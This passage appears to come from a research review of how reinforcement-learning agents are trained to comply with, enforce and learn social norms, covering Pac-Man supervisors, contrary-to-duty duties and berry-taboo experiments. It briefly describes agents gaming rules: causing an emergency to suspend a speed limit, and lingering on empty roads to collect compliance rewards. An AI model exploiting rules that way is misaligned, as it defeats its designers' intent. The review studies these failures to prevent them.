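Here R₀ is the reward for getting to work, R_N the penalty for breaking norms, R_E the reward for praiseworthy acts, and w the ethical weight. Choosing w so that every optimal policy is ethical is called *ethical embedding*. An algorithm first finds the policies that would be best for at least one positive value of w. From these it picks the policy with the highest ethical value and the runner-up, and calculates the weight at which the two are equally good. The civility game has three such policies:

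| Policy | Value for getting to work | Ethical value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Always using the bin is best if 0.59 + 0.24w is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w, that is, if w is above 7. This threshold is consistent with the agent arriving one move later when it uses the bin. With a discount factor of 0.7, it loses 1 point for the extra move and 6 of its 20 points through the delay, and the reward for using the bin has to make up for both. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 7.1 and trained an agent by Q-learning. It learned to take the rubbish to the bin within 1,500 episodes.

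They also prove that a large enough weight exists for any finite environment in which an ethical policy is possible. Every unethical policy has a lower ethical value than the ethical one, so a large enough weight makes this difference outweigh anything the agent could gain by misbehaving.

The proof depends on the agent being able to behave ethically, so the guarantee would not apply if every available move broke a norm. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, points out that it is unclear what could then replace it. The proof also covers only optimal policies, so the agent has to find one. Q-learning will eventually find one in a small world like this.

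The definition of "ethical" is also very demanding. At a weight of 6, the agent already follows every norm. Raising the weight above 7 makes it also perform the supererogatory act every time, which removes the distinction between required and praiseworthy acts that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set out to preserve. On a street with rubbish at every corner, an ethical agent would have to keep cleaning up no matter how late it was for work.

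### How the supervisor judges a move

The civility game needs only one prohibition, but ordinary rules are more complicated. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply this rule, a machine needs definitions under which turning right counts as proceeding and, for example, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

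Neufeld's *normative supervisor* is a program that uses *defeasible deontic logic* to apply such rules to a learning agent. Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and "defeasible" means that a stronger rule or an exception can overturn a conclusion. The permission to turn right can therefore override the ban on proceeding without anyone deleting the ban.

In Pac-Man, the player eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A special pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. Neufeld gave Pac-Man one duty, to be benevolent, and defined how it applies in the game. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into a scared ghost's square counts as eating it.

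If a scared blue ghost is just south of Pac-Man, the supervisor translates the situation into logical facts and combines them with the rules and the constraint that Pac-Man can take only one action at a time. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from premises, then applies the definitions. Moving south counts as eating the ghost, which counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. The supervisor therefore classes the move as forbidden.

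The supervisor can use this result to filter Pac-Man's moves. It removes the forbidden move, and Pac-Man takes the remaining move with the highest estimated value. If every move breaks a rule, the filter allows the moves that break the rules least. The supervisor can also punish Pac-Man during training by deducting 1 from a separate ethical reward for each forbidden move.

Neufeld compared these uses on a grid with three rows, five columns and one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

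| Supervision | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Filter during test games | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Punishment during training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts but made the agent much worse at the game, because the agent had learned to play without the rule. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that detects that a road is private only when it reaches the entrance, and then has to turn back. If the car had been trained with the ban, it could have taken another route from the start.

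Punishment in training avoided this problem, but Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Adding the filter prevented nearly all of these violations, so Pac-Man must usually have had a permissible move. It had probably not learned the optimal policy, and a proof about optimal policies does not guarantee what a trained agent will do. With both punishment and the filter, Pac-Man ate one ghost by accident, when it collided with the ghost just as it ate the special pellet.

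Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies are ethical, since doubling every penalty does not change which policy has the lowest total. A method that ranks compliance above the game score can therefore use a penalty of any size. If the designer instead adds the penalties to the game score, their weight matters, as it did in the civility game. Both methods produced the same behaviour on the small grid.

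The weighted sum and the strict ranking produced very different behaviour in a larger maze with two ghosts. A table of values was impractical there, so the agent estimated values from a few features of the game. With the weighted sum, Pac-Man won 92 per cent of games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game. With the strict ranking, it stayed in its starting square, where it could not break a rule.

What the agent could learn also depended on its input features. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the weighted-sum agent ignored it because its features counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. After Neufeld supplied the colours separately, the agent ate about 0.8 blue ghosts per game and still mostly avoided orange ones.

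### When the medicine cabinet is already empty

Some duties apply only after an agent has breached another duty. Philosophers call them *contrary-to-duty obligations*. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order. In one of the Pac-Man rulebooks in Neufeld's thesis, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but if it eats one, it must stay still while doing so.

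A plain penalty does not handle such duties well. When the cabinet is empty and nothing can be delivered today, the robot can place an order or do nothing. If it loses 1 for any failure of duty, it loses 1 either way, so the penalty gives it no reason to order. Neufeld acknowledged this fault in the supervisor's punishments. When one action is obligatory, the logic forbids all the others, so the second-best action receives the same punishment as the worst.

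The designer could attach a separate penalty to each duty, but would first have to decide whether fulfilling the later duty makes up for breaking the earlier one:

| Outcome | Reward if ordering does not make up for the failure | Reward if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet full | 0 | 0 |
| Not full, order placed | −1 | 0 |
| Not full, no order placed | −2 | −1 |

In the right-hand column, the robot has no reason to keep the cabinet full as long as it orders afterwards. The same arrangement would let Pac-Man eat every ghost in the maze if it stayed still after each one. In the left-hand column, Pac-Man still has a reason not to eat them.

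Rewarding the later duty would be worse, since a robot that earned a point for ordering medicine when the cabinet was empty could earn more points by letting the medicine run out. Rewarding compliance also causes trouble with conditional rules in general. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. In classical logic, this conditional is true whenever there are no pedestrians, so an agent rewarded whenever the rule is true can collect rewards by lingering on an empty road. In some environments, the agent will either linger or ignore the rule, whatever the size of the reward.

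### What temporal logic leaves out

Researchers who train agents to be safe often state the requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually" over a whole run of events. The two Pac-Man duties might become:

- Always: Pac-Man is not eating a ghost.
- Always: if Pac-Man is eating a ghost, it is staying still.

If Pac-Man never eats a ghost, both statements are true. If it eats one and stays still, only the first is false. If it eats one while moving, both are false. An agent that has to satisfy both statements fails in either of the last two cases. Once it has eaten a ghost, it can no longer meet the combined requirement, so a method that maximises the chance of meeting that requirement does not favour staying still over moving, even though the duty to stay still applies only after a ghost has been eaten.

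Neufeld proves more generally that no formula in this logic can directly represent an obligation while being true exactly when the agent complies. Suppose a formula represented "stopping is obligatory". Its negation would represent "stopping is not obligatory", which is a permission to carry on. Nobody can violate a permission, so an agent that stops complies with both the obligation and the permission, each considered separately. The formula and its negation would then both be true of the same run, which is a contradiction.

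Temporal logic is still useful for norms because it can describe the runs in which an agent breaks a rule. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) uses such descriptions to penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. For Pac-Man's later duty, the description would be "at some point, Pac-Man eats a ghost without staying still". Each description has its own penalty, so eating a ghost while staying still incurs one penalty and eating it while moving incurs two.

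### Three rules that Pac-Man cannot all keep

A later version of this method ranks the norms and calculates the penalties needed to enforce the ranking, much as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculated their weight. AIhub describes an agent that had to reach a market by a deadline and avoid dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked higher. The agent learned to break the lower norm only when necessary. It crossed a dangerous area once, because there was no other way out of its starting position, and later took a safe route even though a dangerous one would have let it collect more resources.

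These calculations become impractical in larger worlds. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) report that finding the penalties for just two norms in a small environment had needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory. They therefore trained neural networks with many combinations of penalties and chose the one that best balanced compliance and score.

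The hardest Pac-Man rulebook requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, forbids it to eat ghosts, and requires it to give up a turn after eating one. Pac-Man cannot obey both of the first two rules, and the first has priority. The table compares agents trained with and without this rulebook, all using PPO. The figures are averages over 20 trained agents, each playing 10,000 games.

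| Result per game | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to eat a ghost in time | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Violations of the ban on eating ghosts | 3.64 | 1.10 |
| Failures to give up a turn after eating one | 3.39 | 0.003 |
| Games won | 85% | 90% |
| Average score | 1,498 | 1,030 |

With the rules, Pac-Man ate about one ghost per game, as the higher rule required, and almost always gave up its turn afterwards. This is good evidence that a neural network can learn a duty that arises after a breach, including one that results from a conflict between other duties. It is weaker evidence that the agent would fulfil a duty that meant losing many points, because waiting a turn loses only 1 point, while the penalties that Neufeld and colleagues tried ranged from 50 to 5,000.

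They also abandoned strict rankings. If avoiding collisions had absolute priority, they point out, a self-driving car would never leave the garage, just as the strictly ranked Pac-Man never left its starting square. Their method accepts slightly more violations of a higher norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lower one. The compromise is sensible, but the earlier proof that optimal behaviour will respect the ranking no longer applies, so a designer has to rely on test results.

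### From arguments to a trained agent

Someone has to write the rules and exceptions in all these rulebooks. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) proposes a pipeline that starts from the arguments of people with different interests. In the paper's analogy, Pinocchio is the reward-seeking learning agent, and artificial advisors play the part of Jiminy Cricket.

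For example, the law might forbid speeding, but a passenger could argue that the limit should not apply because a child in the car is dying. Someone else could reply that a better-equipped ambulance is already arriving, which would bring the limit back into force. The advisors represent such arguments and the attacks between them, and a reasoning program works out whether the norm applies in the situation. The agent then learns from these judgements, much as Pac-Man learned from the supervisor's punishments.

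Unlike a single fixed rulebook, this approach includes disagreements between users, manufacturers and the police in the system's reasoning. Alcaraz also provides an algorithm that extracts the arguments behind the advisors' decisions, so a designer does not have to write every exception by hand. This should save a lot of work, but reproducing people's decisions does not show that those decisions are good.

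Alcaraz also studies *norm avoidance*, in which an agent exploits the norms instead of following them as the designer intended. For example, if emergencies suspend the speed limit, an agent in a hurry could benefit from causing an emergency. A penalty for speeding would not prevent this, because the limit would no longer apply. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce such behaviour, and the tests distinguish cases where the agent itself makes a norm inapplicable from cases where something else does.

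### Benevolent towards blue ghosts

Even a perfect guarantee of compliance would show only that an agent can be made to follow a given standard. It would not support the standard itself. If the designer of the civility game reversed the values, forbidding agents to use the bin and praising them for hitting their neighbours, the same algorithm would calculate a weight that made hitting neighbours the best policy, and the proof would be just as valid.

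The word "benevolent" in the Pac-Man rulebook likewise has only the meaning its definitions give it. In the larger maze, Neufeld had to add a definition for the orange ghost, since otherwise a benevolent Pac-Man could have eaten it. On the small grid, adding a permission to eat blue ghosts made the punished agents behave exactly like the agent without rules, eating 0.851 ghosts per game. Neufeld does not claim to have built an ethical agent. Because the work deliberately treats ethical, legal and social norms alike, the supervisor is no better than a plain reward function at distinguishing a moral norm from a convention.

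A defender of explicit rules can reply that people can inspect and dispute them. Anyone who reads that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person can object and ask why orange ghosts are different. The same assumption would be much harder to find in a neural network's weights. Neufeld wants a system that lets people check whether an action complied, which norms applied, and how the conclusion follows from them. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* adds that agents with explicit norms, unlike agents that have only learned which actions to choose, can cite those norms to justify an action even when norms conflict.

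This advantage depends on how the agent uses the rules. If a filter blocks a move, the rule explains why Pac-Man did not make it. An agent trained with punishments chooses moves by the values it has learned, so the supervisor can explain why a move is permissible but not why the agent chose it. Those values can favour a move the rules forbid, as in the games where Pac-Man ate a ghost despite this training.

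In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz argue that often no rigid interpretation captures the "spirit" of a norm, and that neither logic-based nor data-based methods have dealt with this problem. Inspection alone does not solve it either. For example, a robot could comply perfectly with a duty to keep the medicine cabinet full by filling it with expired tablets, which a nurse who knows what the cabinet is for would throw away without being told. Defeasible logic makes it easy for the designer to add a rule about expiry dates, but somebody has to notice that the rule is missing.

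A robot that could set a rule aside whenever it thought the rule defeated its own purpose would also be harder to predict, and it might be wrong about the purpose. It may be better for cars to obey a speed limit even when doing so is sometimes pointless than to let each car decide when the limit matters. In the medicine cabinet case, it would be safer for the robot to report the expired tablets and ask what to do, but it would then have to recognise that something is wrong even though it has broken no rule.

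## The poisonous berry and the pointless taboo: how agents learn to enforce rules

Pac-Man's supervisor detected and punished every breach of the rules automatically. In most human communities, people have to notice and respond to violations themselves, which takes skill. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents that had to learn to enforce rules as well as obey them. For part of the training, groups did better if they punished their members for eating a harmless food as well as a poisonous one.

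### A berry that poisons later

Eight agents gather berries on a small map, where 24 kinds of berry grow, each with its own colour. Each agent sees only the area around it and can move, turn, or fire a "punishing beam" at another agent. Eating a berry earns 4 points, and berries grow back so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them.

Pink berries are poisonous. They earn 4 points like the others, but the poison takes effect 100 steps later, and each berry the agent eats after that earns only 1 point. Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world:

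- No rules: no berry is taboo.
- Important rule: an agent that eats a pink berry becomes *marked*, which means that it changes colour on the other agents' screens but not on its own.
- Silly rule: pink berries and one harmless kind are both taboo, and eating either leaves the same mark.

The beam costs the agent that fires it 20 points and the agent it hits 35. If the target is marked, the agent that fired also receives 35 points, and the mark disappears. The payoffs are therefore:

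| Event | Agent that acts | Agent it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | – |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | – |
| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |
| Punishes a marked agent | +15 | −35 |

At the start of training, the agents have not yet learned what the mark means. An agent that ignores marks gains by firing only if more than 57 per cent of its targets are marked. Even a correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, so a taboo benefits the group only if it prevents enough poisoning to offset these losses.

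Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with the important rule alone and 15 with the silly rule added, for about a billion steps each. Each population had 12 agents with separate neural networks, and eight of them played in each 1,000-step episode.

### Why the agents cannot find the poison alone

An agent that knew about the poison would avoid the pink berry. Suppose the agent eats a berry every ten steps. The poison reduces its reward from each berry by 3 points, starting 100 steps after it eats the pink one. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Köster and colleagues used, this future loss is equivalent to losing about 11.5 points immediately, while the pink berry earns the agent only 4.

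By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about ten other berries and perhaps met several other agents, and any of these events could be the cause. Working out which earlier action led to a later gain or loss is called the *credit assignment problem*. The training method probably made it worse, because the networks learned from stretches of experience 100 steps long, and a pink berry and its first effect would almost never appear in the same stretch. Agents that learned from longer stretches might have less need of a taboo.

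A taboo on a poisonous berry adds a quick punishment to the slow harm of the poison. If eating a pink berry earns 4 points and punishment takes away 35, an agent does better to avoid the berry whenever the chance of punishment is above about 11 per cent, whether or not it has learned that the berry is poisonous.

An early version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), gives a human parallel. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The cooks can generally explain the practice only as a tradition, but they still benefit from it.

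### What the agents learned, and when

The agents first learned to stop firing at unmarked agents, since these shots lost points for both sides. In the groups with taboos, they then became better at hitting marked agents. They learned to enforce the taboos before they learned to follow them, so the number of successful punishments rose, then fell as the agents ate fewer taboo berries.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall. With either set of taboos, it fell quickly. After the initial learning, the groups with taboos also earned more in total than the groups without rules, even counting the losses from punishment. A taboo can therefore protect learners of this kind from a harm whose cause they cannot find on their own.

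At first, the silly rule led to more violations and punishment, as expected with twice as many taboo berries. Later the pattern reversed, and groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one and spent less time poisoned.

To see whether this made the groups better off, Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods and compared total earnings in each. The silly-rule groups earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (roughly 300 to 600 million steps). Testing ten periods makes a chance result more likely, and after a correction for this, only the differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained statistically significant.

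A 2021 draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, describes this limit more openly than the published paper. The silly rule sped up learning and consistently helped agents avoid poison, but it made the group better off only in the middle of training. Possible reasons are the burden of maintaining a useless rule and the general slowness of agents that had learned to be careful.

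The silly rule also did the agents little harm, since it removed only one of 24 kinds of food and food was plentiful. A taboo on half of the harmless berries would have given them even more practice in punishing, but the lost food might have outweighed that benefit.

### Practice in punishing

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. Agents need the same skill to chase and aim at a marked agent whichever taboo it broke, but they must learn to avoid each colour of berry separately. A second taboo gives them more marked agents to practise on, and they can use that skill to enforce the first taboo. The group then punishes agents more quickly and reliably for eating pink berries, which makes it easier for them to learn to avoid those berries.

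If this explanation is right, populations that punish more at the start should later spend less time poisoned. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, early punishment and later time poisoned had a strong negative correlation (−0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance in 15 populations. The weaker correlation is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the silly-rule populations all punished a lot early on and so differed less from one another.

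Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually. They copied agents at different points in training, switched off learning, and placed each copy in an empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. They measured how soon it ate the berry or fired at the marked agent, up to a limit of 30 steps. Agents from the silly-rule groups avoided the pink berry more and punished the marked agent faster. The differences between groups therefore came partly from what each agent had learned, not only from agents reacting to one another.

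The tests fit the practice explanation but do not isolate practice, because the silly rule also changed how often agents were punished themselves. A cleaner experiment would keep one taboo and add computer-controlled dummies that are always marked. If agents with dummies to practise on learned to avoid the poison as fast as the silly-rule agents, practice would be enough to explain the effect.

It is also unclear how much whole communities need this kind of practice. In the simulation, all the agents start out ignorant together, but a child usually grows up among adults who already know how to enforce the local rules. People may not need to learn from their own rewards either. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) studies whether people who watch others punish some violations can work out how to respond to new ones. According to the paper,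 how people learn a society's customs of enforcement is still unknown.

### A bounty on rule-breakers

When RAWL·E agents failed to share their berries, no other agent responded. Köster and colleagues' agents do respond to violations, so their taboos count as norms in this report's sense. But the designers built in most of what makes them norms. They chose which berries were taboo, programmed the mark that reveals a violation, gave the agents a beam for punishing others, and rewarded them for using it on marked agents. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how the rules arose or show that punishment would evolve.

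They compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly declare an act unlawful. Iceland had no public enforcers, and ordinary citizens had to shun outlaws and were allowed to take their property. The comparison is reasonable for a society that already has such an official, but it doesn't explain how a group without one comes to agree on what is forbidden.

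The reward for punishing matters even more. An agent that shoots a marked neighbour receives 35 points and loses 20, so it gains 15, which makes it more like a bounty hunter than an indignant citizen. If the reward were below 20 points, every punishment would leave the punisher worse off, and agents would presumably learn to stop, as they did in the world without rules. An explanation of human norms therefore has to account for the motive to punish. Köster and colleagues suggest that people may have punished those who failed to punish, or that victims may have rewarded those who helped them retaliate, but their simulation includes neither process.

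The experiment also involves less morality than the word "taboo" suggests. The poison harms only the agent that eats it, so the important rule does not directly protect anyone else and is closer to a health rule, such as washing one's hands, than to a rule against hitting. For the agents, the two taboos differ only in the delayed poisoning. The children in Turiel's studies cited the harm when they distinguished hitting from wearing pyjamas, but these agents can learn to enforce both taboos without learning that one of the berries is harmful.

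### Is anyone still enforcing the rules?

Silly rules might also be useful to a group that already knows how to punish. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the distinction between important and silly rules that the berry experiment later used. An important rule was defined as one that directly benefits someone else when it is followed, so both berry taboos would be silly by that definition.

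One example of silly rules comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers, although ethnographers found no practical purpose for many of these customs. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. Others mocked the only man who made his arrows differently, with bright feathers and of unusual length. The customs have religious meaning for the Awá, and "silly" means only that they bring no material benefit to others.

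In the model, agents know the rules but not how many members of their group are willing to enforce them. Each interaction involves a potential victim, a bystander and an outsider who may break a rule. Some group members are punishers, who accept a slightly lower payoff to signal that they will punish violations. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise.

If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider does not. With a share θ of punishers in the group, a victim can expect

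θ × 1 + (1 − θ) × (−1) = 2θ − 1

so, leaving aside the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing, but still finds out whether the bystander was willing to punish. An agent can leave the group whenever it expects to lose by staying.

Suppose 60 per cent of a group's members are punishers, and an agent is as confident of this as if it had met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers its estimate only to 30/51, or 59 per cent. If a crisis first reduces its confidence to the equivalent of having met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, its estimate is still 60 per cent, but meeting one more non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent. The agent may then leave a group that was worth staying in.

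Silly rules give an agent more encounters to learn from. If nine interactions in ten involve silly rules, the agent can observe about ten bystanders for each time it risks losing anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents after such a crisis. When signalling reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, about 75 per cent of the groups with this many silly rules still existed after 250 time steps and had 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and those that survived had first lost most of their members.

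When the share of punishers really had fallen to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules collapsed faster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as a success because the agents were better off leaving. More information helps people leave a failing group as well as stay in a sound one.

In stable groups whose members already had a good idea of how many punishers there were, silly rules only made collapse more likely. If signalling lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02 in each interaction, a punisher who faces ten interactions for every important one loses 0.2 per important interaction. This is as much as a victim can expect to gain from one when 60 per cent of members are punishers.

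The argument therefore applies only to rules that take little effort to maintain, in groups whose members have some reason to doubt each other. The Awá may not fit this description. The men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Some of that work produces usable arrows, but it is still a lot of time to spend finding out whether one's neighbours care about the rules.

The 2018 argument and the berry experiment are compatible, since a silly rule could both train enforcers and show that they are still active. But they lead to different predictions. If silly rules mainly train enforcers, they should matter most where many people are still learning to enforce rules. If they mainly show that enforcers are still active, they should matter most after migration, war or anything else that makes people unsure of one another, even if everyone is already an expert enforcer.

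### Learning what to disapprove of

In both models, the modellers decided in advance what counts as a violation. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents learn this from each other's behaviour. All the agents can access a public record of sanctions. For each occasion when one agent could have punished another, the record includes what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired its beam.

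Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of another agent's behaviour. The designers also built in a motive for agents to punish whatever their group disapproves of.

This can turn a chance pattern of punishment into a norm. Suppose that, early in training, random beams hit agents that neglect a shared task slightly more often than agents that do it. The classifiers learn this difference, so the agents punish neglect more often, which widens the difference in the record. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. In two group tasks, it reduced free-riding, where an agent benefits from others' work without contributing, and helped the agents settle on the same way of cooperating. The agents earned more reward as a result.

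This is better evidence than the berry experiment about how a norm might arise, because the program does not label any behaviour as wrong. But it makes behaviour easy to judge, since agents change colour according to what they have recently done. It also assumes that everyone can see every sanction, which Vinitsky and colleagues compare to gossip or to a database shared by self-driving cars, though real gossip is less complete and less accurate.

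The method also treats every missed opportunity to punish as approval. A driver who does not honk at a bad manoeuvre may approve of it, but may also be tired or afraid of the other driver. If most people disapprove of something but keep quiet, an agent that learns from their behaviour would treat it as accepted.

The most important assumption is that agents want to punish as the group does. This desire to conform replaces the 35-point bounty and is a more plausible description of people, but the designers still had to supply it. It also does not favour good norms over bad ones. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that their agents can settle on worse norms than others they might have reached, so the stability of a norm is no evidence that people ought to follow it.

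### Traffic lights without police

Some rules need no punishment because breaking them is already against the rule-breaker's own interests. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses such rules mathematically, building on earlier work by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay. The model has no neural networks or sanctions.

Two drivers approach a crossing from different roads, and each can stop or go. In one standard version of this game, called chicken, each driver gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 3.5 and the one who stops gets 1. Each driver sees a red or green signal but cannot see the other driver's signal. Both signals are red with probability b, and otherwise one is red and the other green.

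The rule is to stop on red and go on green. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red and will stop, so going is best. A driver who sees red does not know what the other sees. The chance that the other also has red is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.4, the chance that the other driver will stop is 57 per cent. Stopping is then worth about 2.14 and going 2.00, so the driver does best to obey the signal. If b is 0.6, the other driver is more likely to stop, with a chance of 75 per cent. Going is then worth 2.63 and stopping 2.50, so the driver does better to run the red light. Drivers do best to obey the signal only if b is below one half.

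At that limit, drivers who follow the signals average about 2.63. Without signals, the best average they can reach when neither would gain by changing strategy is 2.33, which they get by each stopping at random two thirds of the time. The improvement depends on neither driver knowing the other's signal, since a driver who knew that both signals were red would go.

Puelma Touzel then asks which rules would spread through a population. In *replicator dynamics*, a standard model from evolutionary theory, the share xₙ of people who follow rule n grows at a rate equal to the difference between that rule's payoff fₙ and the population's average payoff f̄:

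(dxₙ/dt) / xₙ = fₙ − f̄

When both signals are red fairly often, most starting mixtures end with all drivers obeying the signals. When this is rarer, a large share of starting mixtures lead to the opposite rule, which is to go on red and stop on green. An arbitrary rule can become stable here because once enough drivers follow either version, a driver who switches does worse.

In this report's terms, the result is a self-maintaining regularity, because the only response to a violation is crashing into the violator. The result also depends on the game. A signal cannot maintain cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always has the higher payoff. It also cannot maintain the taboo on the harmless berry, which gives 4 points whatever the other agents eat. Such rules need something else, such as punishment or people who do not simply choose the highest payoff.

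### Following precedent instead of reward

Joel Leibo, who helped run the berry experiment, has since developed a theory of the second kind. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people fundamentally act by working out what someone like them would do in their situation, and then doing it, rather than by maximising reward. On their theory, the brain finds the answer by *pattern completion*, much as a language model continues a piece of text.

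In one of their examples, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. Remembering that apples are forbidden would have a similar, probably stronger, effect in many more situations. The model never assigns a number to how much Alice wants the apple.

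With enough repetition, a rule can pass from memory into the network itself, and Alice then follows it without recalling it. Leibo and colleagues use this to explain why people usually observe norms automatically, and why they often cannot state a norm exactly, such as how close to stand in a conversation.

Leibo and colleagues' theory also treats a sanction as information about what is appropriate, whereas in the berry world a sanction is a loss of 35 points. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister loses nothing, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. Similarly, a person who saw a neighbour punished for eating a pink berry would become less likely to eat one. Köster and colleagues' agents have to learn to avoid pink berries from their own gains and losses.

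The berry experiment is the strongest evidence among these studies for the reward account, because changing only the taboos changed what the agents learned. It shows that learning from reward is enough to produce enforcement and obedience. But the agents had no other way to learn, so the experiment cannot show that people learn norms this way. The best evidence for the reward account in people is the familiar fact that incentives affect behaviour. Leibo and colleagues accept this fact but argue that pattern completion can also explain it.

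To support their own account, they cite research on Hadza bow makers, who make effective hunting bows but did not know about some of the design trade-offs. Most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This is good evidence that skilled people can follow tradition without calculating the consequences, but weaker evidence against learning from reward, since the agents in the berry world also avoid the poison without knowing what it does.

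Evidence that people respond to a sanction's meaning as well as its severity bears more directly on the disagreement. *Punish and Voice* (2013), which combined a laboratory experiment with a simulation, reports that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a message about the norm. The message would make no difference to someone who responded only to the size of a fine, but a reward maximiser could treat it as a warning of future fines, so this result does not settle the disagreement either.

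Pattern completion may also explain the motive to punish. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) argues that people, like other animals, tend to like what is familiar and find unexpected events unpleasant. Someone who sees unusual behaviour feels worse and is less friendly to the person responsible. This would provide some enforcement without a bounty, although it would discourage unusual kindness as readily as unusual cruelty.

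Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is better mainly because it is simpler. A reward theory needs both a mechanism that maximises reward and a reward function, which the modeller has to specify, often with little evidence to guide the choice. The 35-point reward in the berry world is a fair example. They argue that pattern completion explains the same behaviour with one mechanism and allows people's preferences to change with their experience.

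But that mechanism starts with a network already trained on a vast amount of human culture, including its norms. The modeller no longer has to choose a reward function, but only because the training data supply most of what the theory has to explain. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains less about how culture began. Agents that start with no knowledge of norms are more useful for studying that question, even if they are less like people. Leibo and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that a population will maintain its norms and that newcomers will adopt them.

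The theory is also hard to test because it can explain almost any behaviour. In its terms, people who follow a costly custom are completing a pattern, and people who abandon it for profit are completing a different one, which they learned in a society that values profit. Leibo and colleagues treat rational calculation as another learned practice maintained by sanctions, as when a journal rejects an economist's paper for violating the standard theory of choice. To test the theory, someone would have to predict which pattern a person will follow.

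One way to decide between these theories would be to separate what people have seen from what they stand to lose. Suppose a newcomer to the berry world has never eaten the harmless taboo berry or been punished, but has watched others be punished for eating it. The newcomer then learns for certain that the beam no longer works and that nobody will object in any other way. A simple reward account predicts that the newcomer will eat the berry, while pattern completion predicts that it will hesitate, at least until it sees others eating it. The NormGym test also puts a newcomer into a community with an established rule, though it was not designed to decide between these theories.

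## A newcomer in a community with a hidden rule: the NormGym test

A new member of staff at a care home has to find out where to walk, when to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. They learn most of this by watching others and noticing who gets told off. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of whether artificial agents can do the same.

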